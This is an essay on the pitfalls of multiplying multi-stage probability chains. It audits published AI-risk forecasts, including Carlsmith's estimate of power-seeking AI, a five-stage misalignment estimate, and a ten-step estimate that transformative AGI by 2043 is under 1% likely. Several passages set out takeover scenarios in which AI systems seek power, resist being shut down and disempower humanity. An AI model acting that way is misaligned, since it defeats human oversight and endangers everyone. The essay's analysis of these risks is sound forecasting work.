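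Other readers found none of the three errors obvious in Kaufman's post. One thought the main problem was instead that Kaufman had assigned too high a probability to something unlisted going wrong. By then, Kaufman had made a new version that removed most of that probability, along with steps he thought were very likely to succeed.

The critics are right that "multiple-stage fallacy" is a bad name. The term can mean either splitting an event into stages or doing so badly, which makes it easy to dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it. Before anyone called the method a fallacy, Kaufman wanted to see more examples of people using it and to know whether it had helped them. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters used it "all the time". That is one person's recollection, and good forecasters might have done just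 as well without the method.

### Experiments on splitting a question

Some experimental evidence supports splitting. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) reports two experiments in which graduate business students estimated probabilities for 32 general knowledge questions. The researchers compared direct estimates with estimates calculated from the students' conditional probabilities, using a related event for each question. They repeated the questionnaire to measure consistency, and measured accuracy with a quadratic score, which is based on the squared difference between a probability and the truth. The calculated estimates were more consistent and more accurate.

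This is good evidence that the law of total probability is useful in practice, but much weaker evidence that long chains are. The law takes a weighted average, so someone who answers 0.5 to every question gets 0.5, whereas multiplying six such answers gives 0.016. The average also includes the case where the related event doesn't happen, while a chain leaves out every future in which a stage fails. The experiments therefore tested a kind of splitting that avoids two of the three errors. They also used general knowledge questions, which are quite unlike questions about technology that doesn't exist yet.

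*The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* mathematically derives the random error in a combined estimate from the properties of its parts, and compares it with the error in a direct estimate. Random errors partly cancel. If each of six factors is about 10% too high or too low, independently of the others, the product is typically off by about 25% (√6 × 10%). If a shared bias makes all six 10% too low, the errors don't cancel and the product is 47% too low, as in the example at the start.

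Splitting a question can also make a forecast worse if the parts are harder to judge than the whole, or if there are so many that forecasters get tired. A more relevant experiment would give one group of forecasters a question about the coming year, give another group the same question split into a six-stage chain, and compare their scores.

### Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. The argument is about "APS" systems, which have advanced capabilities, make plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Each probability is explicitly conditional on the earlier premises:

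| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
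| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was not confident in these numbers. Low and high estimates for the premises gave overall probabilities from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith warns about all three problems in the report. He would add a percentage point or two to allow for alternative routes, such as someone building APS systems out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive, or deploying dangerous ones by accident. The 5% is therefore a lower bound even if every number in the table is right.

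Carlsmith does seem to adjust the probabilities of later premises on the assumption that earlier ones are true. Carlsmith explains that the fourth premise becomes much more likely once the second and third are true, because people would then be tempted to deploy dangerous systems. It is less clear that the fifth was adjusted enough. Carlsmith later considered changing it, because a world that allows a trillion dollars of damage may well allow complete disempowerment too. Raising it from 40% to 70% would bring the overall probability to 9%. The first premise's probability also looks too low now that many forecasters expect very capable AI in the 2030s or sooner. Raising that to 95% as well would bring the overall probability to 13%.

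Carlsmith also tried merging stages into a shorter version with three premises, whose probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% multiply to 4.6%. Any future that satisfies all six original premises also satisfies these three, so the shorter version should give a probability at least as high as the longer one. Its answer is instead half a percentage point lower, but that difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in these rough estimates.

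### Soares's objection and Carlsmith's reply

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the number of stages may have driven Carlsmith's 5% estimate. He suggested that people who want to sound reasonably uncertain give each stage a probability of around 50%, so the result for n stages tends toward 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's estimate lies between them.

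If that were the whole explanation, the three-stage version should have produced a clearly higher estimate than the six-stage one, and it didn't. But this isn't a very good test, because Carlsmith had tried to make the two versions consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. It would be better to ask someone who has seen only the three-stage version.

Soares's probabilities for the three premises were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Soares's and Carlsmith's estimates therefore differ by a factor of 17, even though they use the same structure. Soares would say that Carlsmith's numbers are too close to the middle, but much of the disagreement is about AI. Soares expects alignment to be very hard and doubts that society would respond well to warnings.

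Soares's quick guesses for the six premises came to 69%. Some of the drop from 77% is legitimate, since the longer version covers fewer scenarios, but Soares suspected that some of it came from not raising the later probabilities enough, even though he was watching for that mistake.

Carlsmith had also rewritten the argument in terms of survival, which gave a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares pointed out that this doesn't check the estimate, because any one failed premise is still enough for survival. A real check would use a chain in which survival requires several things to go right. In Soares's example, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares didn't endorse these numbers.

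Carlsmith's reply was that humanity might survive without all three. This matters a lot. If there is a 30% chance of survival when at least one of them is missing, the overall chance is

0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3 = 0.46,

about twice as high. Soares's chain makes catastrophe look likely partly by omitting routes to survival, just as Carlsmith's omits some routes to catastrophe. Writing both chains is still useful, because together they give a lower and an upper bound on the risk, like the two methods that Dung recommends.

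Carlsmith also argued that the right number of stages depends on the event. If several stages share a cause, that cause should be a separate premise. In Silver's case, that means estimating how likely Trump is to be a very effective campaigner, then his chances if he is and if he isn't. For AI, Carlsmith suggested a fast takeoff or general incompetence in society as possible shared causes, but doubted that the difficulty of alignment has much to do with when AI arrives. Making the shared cause a premise seems to be the best answer to the multiple-stage problem, because it replaces many small adjustments with one explicit number.

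### A more recent five-stage estimate

The same argument recurred over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and put the risk of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6%. For things to go that badly, in his view:

- someone must build superintelligent agents (90%)
- ordinary training must fail to align them (30%)
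- more sophisticated alignment methods must fail too (30%)
- people must fail to notice the danger and shut the AIs down (40%)
- the AIs must be capable of defeating humanity (80%)

He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. Each of his probabilities was conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed, and he saw Silver's case as different because a candidate who gets through the first few stages is likely to get through the rest. He also pointed out that people often make the opposite mistake, forgetting how many things must be true for an argument to hold.

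Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that labeling a number as a conditional probability doesn't guarantee that it is one. The two 30% figures are a reason to take this objection seriously. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than expected, so the more sophisticated methods should seem more likely to fail too. If their chance of failing is 60% instead of 30%, the total doubles to 5%.

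Harms also objected to judging each stage from a general sense of uncertainty. If someone assigns humanity a 99% chance of surviving ASI in any given year only because 99% sounds reasonable, they get a 63% chance of extinction over 100 years. A long chain can therefore understate the risk if catastrophe requires every stage, or exaggerate it if survival does.

The five stages also leave out misuse, in which someone deliberately uses an obedient superintelligence to do something terrible. Bentham's Bulldog put the chance of that at 8%, about three times his 2.6% for misalignment. He was right to leave misuse out of an estimate that covers only misalignment, but it is a mistake to quote the 2.6% as his total estimate of the risk from AI.

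### Adding a second route

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, show how to include another route without counting any future twice. They use four probabilities:

- p₁: transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than humans, arrives within a given period
- p₂: it takes over the important decisions, given that it arrives
- p₃: its goals conflict with human flourishing, given a takeover
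- p₄: it can't correct its goals when they later turn out to be wrong, given a takeover by AI whose goals were good at first

Catastrophe can happen because the AI is misaligned from the start, or because it starts out aligned and goes wrong later. The total is

P(catastrophe) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

The factor (1 − p₃) restricts the second term to futures that the first leaves out, which is why the two can be added.

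If all four probabilities are 0.5, the first term is 0.125 and the second is 0.0625, for a total of 19%. teradimich also used 0.5 four times in their preferred guess, but multiplied all four together and got 6%. The risk here is three times as high because catastrophe doesn't require all four events.

The second route matters most when the first is unlikely. In one of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, with p₁ = 1, p₂ = 0.3, p₃ = 0.3 and p₄ = 0.5, initial misalignment contributes 9% and later failure 10.5%. In another, where the probabilities are 0.9, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, initial misalignment contributes 77% and later failure 8%. They chose these values to match well-known people's overall estimates, so the scenarios illustrate the formula but aren't evidence about the risk. The formula leaves out misuse and accidents without a takeover, which would need further terms.

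Adding this route to teradimich's estimate has a modest effect. With the upper limits, alignment is solved in 10% of the futures with ASI. If the solution later fails in half of those, and the ASI then has the same 0.9 chance of leaving nobody alive, the extra risk is

0.65 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.03,

which raises the total from 0.53 to 0.56. With 0.5 for every factor, the same change raises the 6% to 9%.

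### Eliciting a conditional probability

Most of these problems come from estimating a late stage without really imagining that the earlier ones happened. A forecaster can make this harder to skip by following a fixed procedure:

1. Describe a world in which the earlier steps have happened. For teradimich's third factor, it might be 2032, with ASI already running and no war or ban having slowed it down.
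2. Ask what else must be true there. Progress was probably fast, which left less time for alignment research, but AI may also have done much of that research.
3. Estimate the next probability for that world only.
4. Repeat the exercise with the steps in a different order, and compare the products.

It can also help to give the steps to different people. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes an AI forecasting system that splits a question into one to five smaller ones. The AI agents that answer these aren't given the main question, so they can't adjust their answers to suit a conclusion. A final agent uses their forecasts as additional information and doesn't have to multiply them. For a chain, each smaller question would have to state that the earlier steps had happened, or the answers would be marginal probabilities instead of conditional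 ones.

Changing the order of the estimates works as a check because the chain rule gives the same joint probability either way. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.6 chance that ASI arrives by 2035 without a disruption, and a 0.9 chance that alignment is unsolved if that happens. The product is 0.54. In the reverse order, the same forecaster gives a 0.8 chance that alignment is unsolved by 2035, and a 0.55 chance that ASI arrives by then without a disruption if alignment is unsolved. The product is now 0.44, so at least one of the four estimates must change.

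To find out which, the forecaster can work out what each answer implies about futures in which alignment *is* solved, which have a probability of 0.2. The first pair of numbers leaves 0.06 for undisrupted ASI with alignment solved, so the chance of undisrupted ASI in those futures is 0.06 / 0.2, or 30%. The second pair leaves 0.16, so the chance is 80%. The forecaster can then consider the more concrete question of whether a world that has solved alignment by 2035 is more likely to have done so with the help of very powerful AI or because AI progress was slow enough to give researchers time.

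## Auditing a ten-step estimate that includes war and regulation

Few published estimates put war, regulation and economic collapse in the same chain as the technology. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders did so in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), and put the probability at 0.4%. They meant all ten of their probabilities to be conditional on the earlier steps, and Sanders answered many critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, so outsiders can check this estimate more closely than most. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI who had won several forecasting prizes.

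### The ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote the paper for a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. The contest defined AGI as something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They took human cost to be $25 an hour and called AI that meets this standard "transformative AGI".

| Step, by 2043 | Probability given the earlier steps | Product so far |
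|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.06% |
| Regulation doesn't derail development | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't | 90% | 0.67% |
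| War doesn't | 70% | 0.47% |
| A pandemic doesn't | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression doesn't | 95% | 0.40% |

The five technical steps come to about 1%, and the five disruptions leave 38% of that.

The bar for transformative AGI is much higher than for ASI. An AI that outperforms every human expert but costs $1,000 an hour wouldn't count, and neither would a cheap one that can do any office job but can't control a robot well enough to fix a sink. Either might still be able to kill everyone, so the 0.4% can't replace the 0.75 in teradimich's estimate, and it isn't an upper limit on the probability of ASI. Sanders thought a more ordinary kind of AGI was much more likely by 2043.

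The estimate also depends heavily on the deadline. The same method gave 41% for 2100. When a reader asked about 2053, Sanders guessed 3% without much thought.

### How the authors defended their numbers

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds". They checked whether they had left out parallel routes or used unconditional probabilities, and concluded that they had done neither.

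On the first point, they said they had kept the steps generic and assumed no particular algorithms. Their one firm assumption was that transformative AGI by 2043 would run on ordinary transistors from expensive factories, and they spent many pages defending it.

On the second point, they gave examples of how much they had adjusted their estimates. Their 46% estimate for chips and power assumes a world that already has the algorithms and very efficient chips, and so has good reason to build factories. Sanders said the figure would be much lower without that condition. They also thought a world on track for transformative AGI was more likely than otherwise to see regulation, war and engineered pandemics, and less likely to see natural pandemics.

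The ten-step estimate includes a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 in a world on track for transformative AGI, and a 75% chance that such a war would delay AI past the deadline, which gives a 30% chance of derailment by war. For depressions, the estimate uses a 10% chance over 20 years and assumes that about half would derail AI.

The authors clearly tried to use conditional probabilities, but a forecaster can adjust every number in the right direction and still be unclear about what each one is conditional on.

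### What "on track" means

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had skimmed the paper, gave three examples of probabilities that he thought the authors hadn't conditioned properly.

The analysis of war focuses on Taiwan, but by the fifth step the world has massively expanded its chip production. Taiwan would probably matter far less in that world.

Ngo's second example was regulation. Heavy regulation would slow down both algorithms and hardware, so if the five technical steps have happened anyway, there probably wasn't much of it. This effect can be large. Suppose there is a 30% chance of heavy regulation, and that it makes the technical steps a tenth as likely. Among futures in which those steps happen, the share with heavy regulation is

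0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.04.

The chance of avoiding it should then be 96%, not 70%.

The last example was about timing. If the technical steps have only a 1% chance of being completed by 2043, any success would probably come just before the deadline. That would leave little time for derailment afterwards, yet the paper gives derailment a 62% chance. At a constant hazard rate, a 62% risk over the whole period implies a risk of only about 10% over the last two years.

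Sanders replied that the disruptions don't come after the technical steps. Once those steps have happened, transformative AGI exists and there is nothing left to derail. The calculation was supposed to be

P(on track) × P(no derailment | on track),

where "on track" means that transformative AGI would arrive by 2043 if nothing derailed it. A pandemic in 2025 could therefore count, even though it came long before the algorithms.

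This is a valid use of the chain rule, and it answers two of the objections. The disruptions can happen at any time over about 20 years, not just in the last few months. Regulation doesn't have to be rare either, because a world can be on track in this sense and then regulate AI heavily. But it makes the paper's description of the factors as steps conditional on "prior steps being achieved" misleading. Someone who takes that description literally will give the last five factors very different probabilities.

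Ngo wasn't satisfied, because the paper also argued that AGI made some disruptions more likely, for example because someone might use it to engineer a pandemic. If AGI doesn't exist until shortly before the deadline, it can't have raised the risk for 20 years. Sanders answered that AGI would come well before transformative AGI, leaving time for it to cause trouble. That is consistent, but the extra risk should then apply only to the years after AGI arrives.

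The objection about Taiwan still partly holds after the clarification. Sanders called it "a great criticism" and said that the authors may have stayed too close to today's distribution of chip production. How much to change the 70% depends on when the war happens. By 2040, a world on track would probably have factories in many countries, but a war in 2028 would come before most of them were built.

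### Disruption and the deadline

Disruption lowers the forecast more if transformative AGI would otherwise arrive close to 2043, because even a short delay could then push it past the deadline. Ben West, another commenter, doubted that losing TSMC would matter so much, since Samsung and Intel were only a generation or two behind. Sanders agreed that transformative AGI was possible without TSMC, but expected a delay of a few years while Nvidia bid for space in Samsung's factories, redesigned its chips to suit them, and waited for new ones. If transformative AGI would otherwise come in the five or ten years before the deadline, such a delay might have an even chance of making it late.

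That is about right. If the arrival date is spread evenly over the ten years before the deadline, a three-year delay pushes 30% of arrivals past the deadline. If it is spread evenly over the last five years, the same delay pushes 60% past the deadline. West accepted the point.

The disruption figures therefore depend on the technical ones. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to substitute their own probabilities, but a reader who raises only the first five, the technical ones, will get a total that is too low. With 90% for each technical step, the total would be 0.59 × 0.377 = 0.22. But anyone that optimistic presumably expects transformative AGI well before 2043. If it would arrive about halfway through the period, the disruptions have half as long to happen. With constant hazards, the chance of avoiding them all then rises from 0.377 to √0.377, or 0.61, and the total rises to 0.36.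 Even this is too low, since AGI due in 2033 would still arrive before 2043 after a three-year delay. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders saw this problem and advised readers who think AGI is near to lower the odds of derailment.

### Links among the five disruptions

Another commenter, zchuang, questioned whether the disruptions were separate, because the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War look like parts of one causal chain. Sanders thought the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century were fairly independent. Sanders also said the authors had estimated the probability of each disruption assuming the others didn't happen.

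If the five figures are properly conditional, their product is correct whether or not the disruptions are linked. If they are marginals, the Fréchet bounds limit the error. The chance of avoiding all five disruptions is at least 0.15, when no two occur together, and at most 0.70, when the others occur only in futures that include the most likely one. Multiplying by the 1.06% for the technical steps gives a total between 0.16% and 0.74%. Dependence among the disruptions can't raise the total to 1%, so zchuang's doubt is reasonable but doesn't undermine the title's claim.

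### Events that speed AI up

A more damaging criticism is that all five non-technical steps can only lower the estimate. Erich Grunewald, another commenter, pointed out that a conflict between great powers might make transformative AGI more likely. The paper has a separate step for the harm that a war does to AI progress, but any help has to be hidden somewhere in the technical steps, if the authors counted it at all. Grunewald put the chance that an invasion of Taiwan would raise the odds of transformative AGI by 2043 at perhaps 20%, and higher if it came before about 2030. (This is close to the 18% from the small Manifold market on whether such a war would shorten timelines.)

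Ngo turned this into a calculation. He suggested three events that could put the world back on track, or "rerail" it:

- an international race to build AGI, like the race for nuclear weapons
- an expensive but superintelligent AGI that makes key scientific breakthroughs
- an economic boom that pours money into AI

If each has a 5% chance of doing this, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. The law of total probability then gives

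P(transformative AGI by 2043) = 0.0106 × 0.377 + 0.9894 × 0.143 = 0.145.

Ngo rounded a little earlier and got 14.2%. Either way, the result is more than 30 times the original, and nearly all of it comes from futures that the paper's chain leaves out. Assigning 1% to each event still gives a total of 3.3%, and assigning just 0.2% gives 1%, which is enough to make the paper's title doubtful.

Ngo's version is a bit generous because it counts every world that gets back on track as a success, though such a world could presumably be derailed again. Applying the same 0.377 to both groups lowers the 14.5% to 5.7% and the 3.3% to 1.5%. Some discount is surely right, but perhaps not the full 62%, since a race that began because of a war has already survived the start of that war.

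Ngo also gave the best reply to his own argument. If only 1% of futures are on track, most of those are barely on track, while most of the other 99% miss by decades. It is therefore easier to push the first kind off track than to bring the second kind onto it. This is a good reason to choose 1% instead of 5%, but a number as low as 0.2% is hard to justify for a technological race between great powers.

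Sanders didn't dispute the calculation. He said that the authors hadn't explicitly given these scenarios any probability, and that it was "very reasonable" to do so and end up with much higher numbers.

Adding a 3% route raises the estimate from 0.4% to about 3.4%, which is a problem for the paper because its main claim is that the probability is below 1%.

### The technical steps

Ngo cared more about whether the answer was 3%, 30% or 60% than whether it was 1% or 3%. Removing all five disruptions raises the total only from 0.4% to 1.06%, so disruption can't account for the larger differences. Any answer above a few percent has to come from higher probabilities for the technical steps or from routes that bypass them.

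Ngo suspected that these steps were all closely related. Better algorithms, faster learning, lower running costs and better control of robots could all result from the same underlying progress. More chips and power would help that progress, which would in turn raise demand for chips and power.

The size of this effect depends on whether the authors conditioned their estimates as thoroughly as they say. Suppose the five technical figures are really marginals. Suppose also that AI progress is fast in a tenth of all futures, where each technical step has a 90% chance, and that in the rest each step has whatever lower chance keeps its average at the paper's figure. All five steps then happen in 6.2% of futures instead of 1.06%, and the total estimate rises to 2.3%. Someone who believed every number in the paper, but read the technical ones as marginals, could reasonably reach an estimate about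 six times as high.

It would be hard to raise the estimate much further this way. If 16% is the overall chance that running costs fall below $25 an hour, then the chance of all five technical steps happening can't exceed 16%, however closely they are linked. With the paper's 38% chance of avoiding disruption, the total can't exceed about 6%.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had a more basic objection, which was that he didn't understand what some of the probabilities referred to. Algorithms and computing power largely substitute for each other, so it isn't clear what it means to have good enough algorithms but not enough computing power. He guessed that, with far more computing power and some fiddling, machine learning from 2013 could do more or less anything that the methods of 2023 could. Sanders answered that the 60% was for algorithms that could learn nearly any human task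 with *realistic* amounts of time and computing power. Under that definition, the first step already includes some of what the second and third cover.

Christiano compared the structure to adding up five random quantities, each equally likely to be above or below its average. The sum has an even chance of being above its own average, but the chance that all five quantities are above theirs is only 1 in 32. If excellent algorithms can make up for mediocre chips, then requiring every part to pass its own test makes the estimate much too low. Correct conditioning doesn't fix this, because the chain rule gives the probability of passing all five tests even if the AI doesn't need to pass them all.

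The comparison is somewhat unfair to the paper. Its third step allows for AI that needs much less computation than a human brain, and Christiano withdrew part of his criticism after reading that section more carefully. He still thought the paper multiplied too many requirements together.

Christiano also noticed the same evidence appearing in several places. The paper uses the slow progress of self-driving cars to argue that AI may learn too slowly. But it also says that the algorithms aren't good enough yet and the computers aren't powerful enough, and either problem would explain the slow progress on its own. A forecaster who lowers three probabilities because of one disappointing technology has counted it three times. This mistake is easy to make in a long chain, and checking whether each number is conditional won't necessarily reveal it.

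### Whether the numbers themselves were too low

The remaining disagreement was about the 16% for running costs, the lowest figure in the chain, and had little to do with how to combine probabilities. The 16% rests on an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ computing operations a second. The paper allowed for a wide range around this, and Sanders mentioned 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵ for early AGIs. Christiano thought the estimate was far too high. By his calculation, it implied that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, should behave like a brain with about 1,000 neurons. Sanders denied believing this and said that early AGIs would be inefficient by later standards, as most new technologies are.

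Sanders said that some arguments could easily persuade him to lower his brain estimate, and that making it 10 to 100 times smaller would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. Adding the full 20 points would raise the total to only 0.9%.

They disagreed more deeply about what happens once AI can do research. Christiano thought AI could automate research and development before it mastered physical work, and would then solve robotics and the remaining problems much sooner. Sanders expected some acceleration and had included it in the estimate, but thought computing power would limit the benefit. If AI did half the work at OpenAI, which he said had about 400 employees, the company would have the equivalent of 800. He didn't think that would be path-breaking when researchers still had to wait for their experiments.

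The table separates the corrections by type. Each row changes only one thing in the original estimate.

| Change | Type of problem | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.40% |
| War figure rises from 70% to 90% because chip factories have spread | Dependence | 0.51% |
| The five disruptions overlap as much as possible | Dependence | 0.74% |
| A common factor links the technical steps | Dependence | 2.3% |
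| Three events that speed AI up, at 1% each | Omitted routes | 3.3% |
| The same three events, at 5% each | Omitted routes | 14.5% |
| Running-cost figure rises from 16% to 36% | Individual number | 0.90% |
| Every technical step has an 80% chance | Individual number | 12% |

Mistakes about dependence could make the 0.4% several times too low. Getting close to the forecasts of people who expect transformative AGI by the 2030s also requires rejecting some of the probabilities for the technical steps or finding other routes to AGI.

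### How the estimate looks in late 2026

Some of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's assumptions can already be compared with what has happened, although nobody can score their forecast for 2043 yet. Rapid progress alone doesn't refute the forecast, because they expected "stunning advancements" in AI that would still fall short of their standard.

Algorithms have improved quickly. In spring 2026, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project revised their estimate of how often the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles, from every 5.5 months to about every four. At the new rate, tasks would become about eight times as long in a year, rather than 4.5 times. The trend covers software, where AI can practice easily and check its own work, so it is weaker evidence about the second step, which also requires AI to learn physical jobs.

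The world's AI computing capacity is also doubling every seven months, or growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, according to a finding by the research group Epoch AI cited in the sources for 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* Some of this growth comes from better chips, or from factories switching to AI chips from other products, and neither can continue forever. The estimate's fifth step also requires an enormous expansion of factories and power plants. Still, 46% looks low for a world that is assumed to have the right algorithms, cheap AGI and good robots already.

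The ten-step estimate's pessimism is most likely to be justified for robots and physical work. Many of the recent forecasts that look much more optimistic leave out physical work. For example, the expert panel whose figures imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 was asked only about non-physical tasks.

Even with physical work included, 0.4% was an outlier when it appeared. The more cautious of the two forecasts in Grace and colleagues' survey, from the same year, was 10% by 2037, which is 25 times as high for a date six years earlier. Differences in wording and definition would have to matter a great deal to explain that gap.

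None of the five disruptions has derailed AI so far, and about three and a half of the 19.5 years between the paper and the deadline have passed. If the risk were spread evenly over that period, the chance of avoiding all five for the remaining years would now be 45% instead of 38%, which would raise the total from 0.40% to 0.48%. The true change is probably smaller, because the authors expected AI itself to cause some of the risk, and that part comes later.

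The evidence about technology could matter much more. Suppose the progress since 2023 was ten times as likely in a world on track for transformative AGI by 2043 as in one that wasn't. This number is invented, but it isn't extreme. Someone who accepted the paper's 1.06% for the technical steps in 2023 should now estimate about 10%, and multiplying that by the updated 45% for avoiding disruption gives a little over 4%. Even a reader who found nothing wrong with the original calculation would then have a reason to reject the title's claim that transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely.
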